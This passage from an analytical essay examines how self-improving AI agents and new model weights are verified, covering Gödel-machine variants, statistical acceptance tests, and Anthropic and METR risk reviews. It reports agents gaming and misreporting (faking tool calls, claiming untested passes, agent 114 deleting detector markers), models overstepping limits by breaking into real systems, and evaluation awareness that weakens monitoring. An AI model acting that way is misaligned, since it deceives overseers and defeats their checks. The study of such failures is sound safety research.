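Dalrymple and colleagues note that their approach does not depend on how developers produced the AI. The guarantee therefore still holds after retraining, without a new proof, if the verifier checks every plan. The water heater's limit of ten minutes is the same for the old weights and the new ones. The weights don't appear in L3M's theorems about permissions either, and Lean rejects a wrong proof no matter which model wrote it. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to turn networks into ordinary code, however, retraining would produce a new program that needs its own proof.

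Retraining the model can still make an error in the world model more harmful. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the plans the verifier would approve is dangerous. If the old model's choices are unrelated to these errors, about one approved plan in 10,000 will go wrong. A new model might learn that the dangerous plans earn more reward and propose nothing else. The verifier would approve them all, and every one would go wrong. An estimate of ε from the old model's behaviour may therefore be useless after retraining. A limit that is true for every possible plan, such as the maximum rate at which the water warms, still holds after retraining.

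The new model may also bypass the checker. Eisenach and colleagues note that no token controls what the model writes to its human user. A more persuasive model might talk the user into giving it more permissions, and all the theorems about permissions would still hold.

If the world model is right and no such route exists, the safety guarantee holds for any weights, even random ones, so it gives developers no reason to choose the new weights over the old.

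## Self-improving agents that test their changes instead of proving them

Since 2024, several research groups have built systems that share the Gödel machine's goal, and often its name, but judge a rewrite by how well it does on tests instead of requiring a proof. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a line of work from Gödel Agent, a program that changes its own code while running, to the Darwin Gödel Machine and then the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The best-known of these systems rewrite only the scaffold around a language model and leave its weights unchanged.

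### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the proof requirement in *Darwin Gödel Machine* because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. They note that even a seemingly useful tool, such as one for running tests, may help a coding agent in one setup and confuse it in another, depending on the model's training and the task.

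Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a short program that gives it two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views files or overwrites them whole. The agent solves programming tasks, and because its scaffold is also code, it can work on that too. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
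2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed, chooses one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts more tasks, up to 200 for the strongest agents.

A child joins the archive even if it scores lower than its parent. Any agent in the archive that has not reached a perfect score can become a parent again, with a probability proportional to

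1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, while one that solves a fifth has a weight of 0.047. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight is down to 0.05, and the system picks the weaker one almost as often. The main run benefited from this patience. Twice, at rounds 4 and 56, an ancestor of the best agent scored below its own parent, and a rule that accepted only immediate gains would have rejected both.

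After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problem reports from Python projects. On Polyglot, a set of shorter tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Useful changes included viewing selected lines of a file, replacing a single passage instead of the whole file, and making several attempts at a task and having another model choose the best. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The system discarded nearly half of the new agents in that run because they could no longer edit code.

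The Darwin Gödel Machine changed ordinary code but never the weights of any model, so its results are evidence only about changes to code. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents could rewrite their own training scripts, but they left this for later because training a model takes so much computation. They also kept the archive, the rule for choosing parents and the tests fixed. The system therefore rewrites much less of itself than Schmidhuber's design would.

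### Where the gains came from

Zhang and colleagues ran several reduced versions of the system for comparison:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

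The archive mattered most, since the system made almost no progress without it. When the starting agent made all the edits, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, so at most 11 points of the full system's 30-point gain came from the recursive part of the design, in which better coding agents also become better at editing agents. The comparison also favours the full system, because it cost about twice as much to run. The full system's gain is probably not just luck, because three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

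The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the whole benchmark. The starting agent had scored about the same on both, so part of the apparent gain probably came from picking an agent, out of dozens, that happened to suit those 50 tasks.

Improvements did not always carry over to other models. The scaffold the system developed on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the score of the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5%. But the scaffold it developed on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini raised each Claude model's score by only about one point.

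### A perfect score without a fix

Zhang and colleagues also tried to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from writing out imaginary tool calls and their results as plain text, which it sometimes did in long sessions. It might report that all the tests had passed when it had run none. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log at every real tool call. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a call. The score ran from 0 to 2, and an agent could get more than 1 on a task only if the detector found no imitation.

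Agent 96 scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2 after only two rounds of edits, one of which removed the markers from the log despite instructions not to change them. Without the markers, the detector could not catch invented tool calls, so the model could keep making them.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they found that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the agents could see it. Hiding the code did not prevent the gaming, because the program under test produced the evidence that the detector relied on. A robot that can reach the cable of its own reward sensor can tamper with its evidence in the same way. Requiring a proof would not have helped if the detector's score had been the utility function, since removing the markers did raise that score.

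### The Huxley, Red Queen and Mendel machines

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that an agent's own benchmark score does not always match its potential for further self-improvement. The Huxley machine therefore chooses which agent to modify next by pooling the results of each agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solve 20 of 50, while agent B solves 4 of 10 and its descendants solve 30 of 50. The pooled rates are 43% for A and 57% for B, so the machine favours B.

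This is closer to Schmidhuber's target theorem, in which a change's value also depends on everything that follows from it. The paper shows that, under certain assumptions, exact knowledge of an agent's potential in this sense would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. The Huxley machine can only estimate this potential from the tests run so far, but it did better than earlier methods on SWE-bench and Polyglot.

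The Red Queen Gödel Machine improves its evaluators along with its agents. It changes evaluators only at set points in the search, and then deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator. In one coding experiment, an evolved code reviewer supplied a score in addition to the ordinary tests. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* reports that the best agent solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a Huxley-style search with fixed evaluators.

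Both agents used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. In a standard scaffold, the same model solved 68.8% of tasks at that setting and 83.0% at the high one, so letting it reason for longer raised the score about as much as the whole search did. At the high setting, the evolved scaffold added less than three percentage points.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, changed the evidence that an agent sees when it edits itself. Earlier systems showed it a single failed task. The Mendel machine can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, which may reveal a recurring weakness, or an attempt at the same task by an agent from another branch of the family tree. The Mendel and Huxley machines then started from the same agents, and each made 24 edits and ran 200 evaluations:

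| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot (60 tasks) | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro, using the Polyglot scaffold | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |

The Mendel machine leads on SWE-bench Verified by three tasks out of 60, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford few independent runs. The last row shows that gains on one test may not carry over to another, since the Huxley machine's edits added 27 points on the benchmark that guided them but lost three on a harder one. Better model weights also improved results more than better scaffolds did over this period. With a 2026 model, the starting agent solved 68.3% of its SWE-bench tasks, more than the Darwin machine's best agent did after two weeks of search.

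### An error budget for all future changes

Unlike these searches, the Statistical Gödel Machine, from Wu and colleagues at Fudan University and elsewhere, limits the chance of ever adopting a change that does not help. It does this by separating the proposal of a change from its confirmation. The system may generate candidates by any method and compare them on development data any number of times. It then freezes one candidate and fixes the statistical test and the tolerated risk of error, α, before running the old and new versions on fresh examples.

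Each version gets a score between 0 and 1 on each example, so the difference between them lies between −1 and 1. In one of the tests that Wu and colleagues describe, the system fixes the number of examples n in advance, calculates the average difference X̄ and accepts the candidate only if

X̄ − √(2 ln(1/α)/n) > 0

The subtracted term allows for luck. If the new version is really no better, the probability of passing is at most α.

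If each useless edit has a 5% chance of being accepted, 100 of them could let about five through. Wu and colleagues therefore limit the total risk over the system's lifetime to a level such as 5% and divide it among all the confirmation tests, including those that candidates fail. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most 5%, however many edits the system proposes and however it chooses them.

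The cost is a growing number of tests. Suppose the new version scores 0.02 higher on average. A single test at 5% needs n to be about 2 ln(20)/0.02², or 15,000 paired comparisons. With a lifetime budget of 5%, the number depends on how quickly the shares shrink:

| Confirmation test | Share halves each time | Share for test k is 5%/(k(k + 1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18,400 | 18,400 |
| 10th | 49,600 | 38,500 |
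| 100th | 361,600 | 61,100 |

A gain half as large would need four times as many comparisons in every row. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the strength of the evidence from any one confirmation test has a fixed cap, the system will almost certainly accept only a finite number of changes, even if it runs forever. Endless improvement would need stronger and stronger evidence, or some justified way of sharing evidence between tests.

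The guarantee is much weaker than a target theorem. It covers the average score on a stated distribution of examples, so a change that causes rare disasters can pass if it still raises the average. It does not compare the change with what further searching might find. The system must also be unable to alter the evaluator or the record of how much budget it has used. Most importantly, the test examples must come from the same distribution as the inputs in real use. Whether they do is the unknown that could cause the one-weight model to fail. If the users change, the old certificates no longer apply.

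Wu and colleagues first tried the method on a program for numerical integration, where they could calculate the true value of every change. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposed changes each. When the system adopted any change that did well in a quick check on eight tasks, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that did not help. No run did so with the error budget. The final success rate was also slightly higher with the budget (77.7% against 75.8%), but the method used about nine times as many comparisons. Testing every change at the 5% level, without a shared budget, worked just as well and used slightly fewer comparisons.

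In a second simulation, with noisier results, the shared budget reduced the percentage of runs with a wrong acceptance from 3–4% to 0.2% or less. Nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that made no difference, and it also blocked some useful changes, so the system performed worse overall.

Another experiment did change learned weights. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and then continued training three copies at different learning rates. They chose the copy that did best on development images and ran a confirmation test, comparing it with the original on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool. Only the new network was right on 3,941 draws, and only the old one was right on 954, a gain of 11.9 percentage points, so the system adopted the new weights. The next candidate, trained from those weights, had gained 0.4 points on the development images. In its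 confirmation test, only the candidate was right on 401 draws and only the current network was right on 405, and the system rejected it.

So a statistical rule can accept or reject an update to a whole network without anyone explaining what the weights do. But a gain of 12 points is easy to detect, and, as Wu and colleagues point out, two attempts are too few to show how often the method would err over a long series of edits.

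### Fixes that break something else

A change that fixes one failure may cause another. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when agents write new rules for themselves. After a failure, the agent drafts a rule, and a separate program decides whether to keep it. Where possible, this program replays up to three earlier failures and up to two "protected" cases, which include behaviour that used to work. To pass, the rule must raise the relevant score on at least one failure by 0.05 or more, without lowering any score on any replayed case by that much.

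Over 16 runs with four language models, the program rejected 383 rules after such replays. Of these, 211 (55%) had fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged protected behaviour. The program accepted another 420 rules after replays, so about a third of the replayed rules that fixed their failure also damaged protected behaviour. The true share could be higher, because two protected cases are a tiny sample of what an agent does, or lower, because agents behave differently from run to run and some of the apparent damage may have been chance.

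The agents proposed 2,306 rules in all, and most never went through this test. When a replay was impossible or inconclusive, the program only checked whether the failure became less frequent in the next three sessions, a check that cannot reveal side effects.

Rules that pass their tests individually can also do harm together. In one run, the agent with self-written rules started slightly ahead of an unmodified copy and ended slightly behind, while its active rules grew from 13 to 70. Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules may have conflicted or competed for the model's attention. Agents with the system scored higher than unmodified ones in all 16 comparisons, but only two differences were statistically clear. In no run did the agent keep every rule without testing, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from the tests.

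An edit's side effects matter more as an agent improves. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, prove that an edit raises the overall average if its gains on failed tasks outweigh its possible losses on the rest. Suppose an edit fixes a quarter of an agent's failures. If the agent fails 20% of its tasks, the edit gains 5 percentage points, and breaking 6.25% of the agent's successes would cancel that gain. If the agent fails only 5%, the edit gains 1.25 points, and breaking about 1.3% of the successes would cancel it.

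This limits what a cautious rule can approve. Suppose the rule allows an average change of up to 0.05 on tasks that used to succeed, counts all of it as a possible loss, and adds 0.02 for measurement error. For an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, the total allowance is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.0675. Fixing every remaining failure would gain only 0.05, so the rule can never approve another edit. Cai and colleagues show that measuring each edit's actual losses can raise the limit, but that confirming ever smaller gains can take more and more evaluation.

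### Failures that survive their discovery

A system may keep running a faulty program even after a failure is found. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models optimize programs that must check permissions before they act. One optimized program stored the result of a permission check and repeated the check only when the version number of the user's access token changed. The program did less work and passed every test. The researchers then changed the service so that a permission could be withdrawn higher up the chain without changing the version number. The optimized program kept acting on withdrawn permissions, while the original, which checked every time, remained correct.

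The researchers added tests that exposed the fault, but the system still ranked programs by their old scores. As a result, it kept selecting an unsafe program in 22 of 48 runs with archive-based search, including runs that used parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine's code. All 22 archives also contained a correct program. When the researchers recalculated the scores with the new tests, the system chose programs that passed all of them. Separate tests that the search had never used still revealed unsafe behaviour in 3 of the 48 runs.

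Failures can also persist when the tests are up to date. Many systems keep the current program if no candidate passes, even when the current program has failed too. In 14 such cases, this rule always left the unsafe program running, while reverting to the original program always restored safety. But a change in the service can make the original unsafe as well. Zhang and colleagues recommend running an earlier program only if it passes the current tests, and pausing if none does. In their main experiment, this policy ended with fully correct programs that saved more than 43% of running costs, not counting the tests.

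### Cases that no one tested

Testing lets an agent adopt changes whose benefit no one knows how to prove. For example, the tool that replaces a single passage in a file is useful because of how a particular language model uses it, and nobody can derive that from axioms. A system that required proof would have kept the original tool and might still be solving 20% of SWE-bench tasks.

Tests can easily miss rare failures, whereas a proof also covers the cases that no one tested. If a program passes 15,000 independent random tests without an error, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 5,000, at the 95% confidence level. At a million actions a day, that would mean about 200 failures daily. The test results are even weaker evidence if the system has used the same tests to choose its edits, because the search then favours programs whose faults the tests miss.

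Proof alone would not have solved the permission problem. A proof that the optimized program was safe would have needed the premise that permissions change only when the version number does, and the new service made that premise false. Unlike a record of passed tests, though, the proof would have included the premise explicitly, so the people changing the service could have found it.

Designers can test whether an edited scaffold solves more tasks and also require a proof of any property that must hold in every case and is simple enough to state. One such property of ordinary code is that every real tool call writes a marker to the log. A checker that required a proof of this property would have rejected the edit that gave agent 114 its perfect score.

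## How laboratories decide to accept new weights

The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted new weights for a small image classifier after 25,000 paired comparisons with the old ones. AI companies replace far larger models on broader but much less exact evidence: capability tests, alignment evaluations (searches for behaviour the developers did not want), monitoring, and a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. AI systems also do much of the work of building their successors, so each model a company accepts helps to produce the next one.

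### How much of the work AI does

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). In June, Anthropic said its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025.

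Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. METR (2026), a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, estimated the difference with a standard economic formula:

increase in a researcher's output = M^β

Here M is the growth in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = ½, output rises by a factor of 2.83. METR's other models also gave factors above 2, but they all assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If half the new code were padding, M would be 4 and the factor would be 2.

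By August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, up from below 1% in February. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) explains that "leading" means completing most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. The grader found no fully autonomous tasks. The figure therefore depends on Claude models assessing Claude's work, and the share of tasks Claude leads may differ from its share of the difficult parts of research.

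METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, to measure how much the company's AI research and development had sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models to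 benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in Anthropic's relative speed, and without AI Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

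Salvaggio objects that the benchmarks use tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, which are also the tasks that reinforcement learning trains models to do. He cites an experiment in which models tackled the research questions of unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The models could build experiments, but they did not change course when an approach was failing. This is a good reason not to extend the trend to fully autonomous research, but the measured speed-up could still be real, since people can choose the direction while models do the rest.

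Anthropic's figures can show that AI now helps build AI on a large scale, but not how typical the company is. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", but that announcement alone gives no comparable measure of the share of its research that AI leads.

### The case for a new model

The most important decision for self-improvement may come before a model's release, or without one. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers two models that the public cannot use. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, compares the stronger one, Model 2, with the released model Claude Mythos 5. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the general index, about a month's progress, but it scored 62.8% against Mythos 5's 50.3% on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. A general score can therefore fail to reflect most of a gain in the ability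 that drives further improvement.

Capability tests are also becoming too easy for the strongest models. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. Based partly on additional information from Anthropic, METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic's own best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning that models score too near the top for the tests to tell them apart.

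Monitoring covers real work as well as tests. IT之家 reports that one system checks agents' actions before they happen. In August it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system checks completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review about 50 of them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines this evidence in a written argument about misalignment based on eight claims, such as "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and "Threat modeling is sufficient". It breaks the risk from each kind of misalignment into the probability that the misalignment occurs, the harm it would do, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

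A risk estimate made by multiplying small probabilities can be too low if those probabilities depend on the same assumption. Suppose that if models lack covert abilities, the chance of serious misalignment is 1% and safeguards miss a tenth of it, which leaves a risk of 0.1%. If models do have covert abilities, the chance is 10% and safeguards miss nine-tenths, which leaves 9%. A reviewer who is 95% sure that models lack covert abilities should put the total risk at about 0.55%, over five times the 0.1% estimate, and most of it comes from the case the reviewer thinks unlikely. Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail if its claim about covert abilities were false.

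### Compared with a target theorem

Anthropic has something in place of most parts of a target theorem, the statement that switching yields more utility than carrying on:

| Part of the target theorem | Anthropic's nearest equivalent | What a proof would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Benchmark scores, and a definition of misalignment based on what a reasonable, fully informed person would object to | One formula that covers both |
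| Environment | Test settings, trial use inside the company, and eight ways a model might contribute to a catastrophe | Axioms that cover everything else that might happen |
| Comparison with the old system | Scores of old and new models on the same tests | The value of keeping the old model |
| Effect on later changes | A few of the eight pathways, such as a model poisoning its successor's training data | The value of every later model that either choice leads to |

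The last row lacks a true counterpart. Both sides of the target theorem's inequality include the effects of all later rewrites. Anthropic's misalignment assessment covers only existing models. It includes the risk that one of them might deliberately corrupt a successor, but thezvi points out that it excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. If a model accidentally wrote a bad training script that spoiled the next model's behaviour, this part of the assessment would not count the damage.

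Anthropic has to judge separately whether a new model is more capable and whether it is safe enough. A target theorem would settle both at once, but only if someone could write a utility function that weighted each correctly.

### Models that suspect a test

Tests support a decision about real use only if the model behaves in much the same way during testing and in use. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation.

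Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the cases it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 960 of 1,000 test cases as tests, the testers should expect to see it misbehave twice. If it classifies only 100 of every 1,000 real cases as tests, it will misbehave in 45 of them. More tests of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the rate in testing, but not of the rate in real use. The one-weight model had a similar problem when its users changed the mix of inputs, but here the model itself may be able to distinguish test inputs from real ones.

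A model that thinks it might be in a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. Anthropic argues that this awareness only partly undermines its alignment evaluations, but acknowledges that it may be more common than the company believes. thezvi replies that the evaluations lose much more of their value if the model is dangerously misaligned, because such a model has the most reason to behave differently in a test. thezvi's argument is stronger, since a dangerously misaligned model is the most important case to detect. thezvi also considers the evidence that models lack covert abilities circular, because it comes largely from evaluations, and recognising evaluations would be one of those abilities.

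Models can also mistake a real environment for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Making tests more convincing would not necessarily prevent this, because the models were too ready to believe they were in a test.

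### What outside reviewers found

METR has reviewed Anthropic's case several times in 2026 and agreed with the overall rating each time, but with serious reservations. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model could not do the research.

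In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk as of July was low, as Anthropic had concluded, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and drew only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

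Limited capability is an awkward reason to approve a step in self-improvement, because the process is meant to remove that limit. The argument weakens with every successful round, even if alignment does not change. The time limit for the water heater does not have this weakness, because it does not depend on the AI.

The reviewers also depend on the company for evidence. METR took no payment for its November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. A formal proof would reduce the need for an independent reviewer, because anyone could run the checker. However, if the weights were secret, someone with access to them would still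 have to confirm that the proof was about the right model.

A good safety record would not be enough to show that a new model is safe. If companies had accepted 20 new models without a catastrophe, and each carried the same independent risk, that risk could still be as high as 14% per model at the 95% confidence level. Even this calculation assumes too much, because each model is more capable than the last and may not carry the same risk.

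### Thresholds and waiting periods

Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware locks and Dalrymple's gatekeepers would require proof that new weights are safe, but not that they are better than the old ones. Anthropic's proposals rely on other conditions. In June the company wanted AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their successors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, including to training processes. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside tests, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build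 the next.

The argument for a threshold is that a company should decide what it will do before it has a valuable model it wants to use. thezvi wants companies to honour their thresholds even when a case seems harmless, because they can always find a reason for an exception. But if a rule can never be relaxed, companies will make it lenient from the start. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research in the August report.

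A threshold also has to be measurable. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and allowed that the speedup might already exceed that factor. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a rule took effect at exactly 2, estimates between 1.1 and 2.9 could not show whether it applied. A more cautious rule that took effect once the upper end of the estimate passed 2 would already apply.

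Waiting periods are meant to keep a model from helping to train its successor before outsiders have finished assessing it. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that research speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. Human review does not speed up at the same rate. METR spent 11 weeks (77 days) at Anthropic, which is within the range Amodei suggests, but its review of the July models' research abilities appeared 113 days after the date the risk report covered.

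A fixed wait helps only if the reviewers find the problem before it ends. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, and Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it. The company found it in August while gathering records for METR, at least three months after a 90-day wait would have ended.
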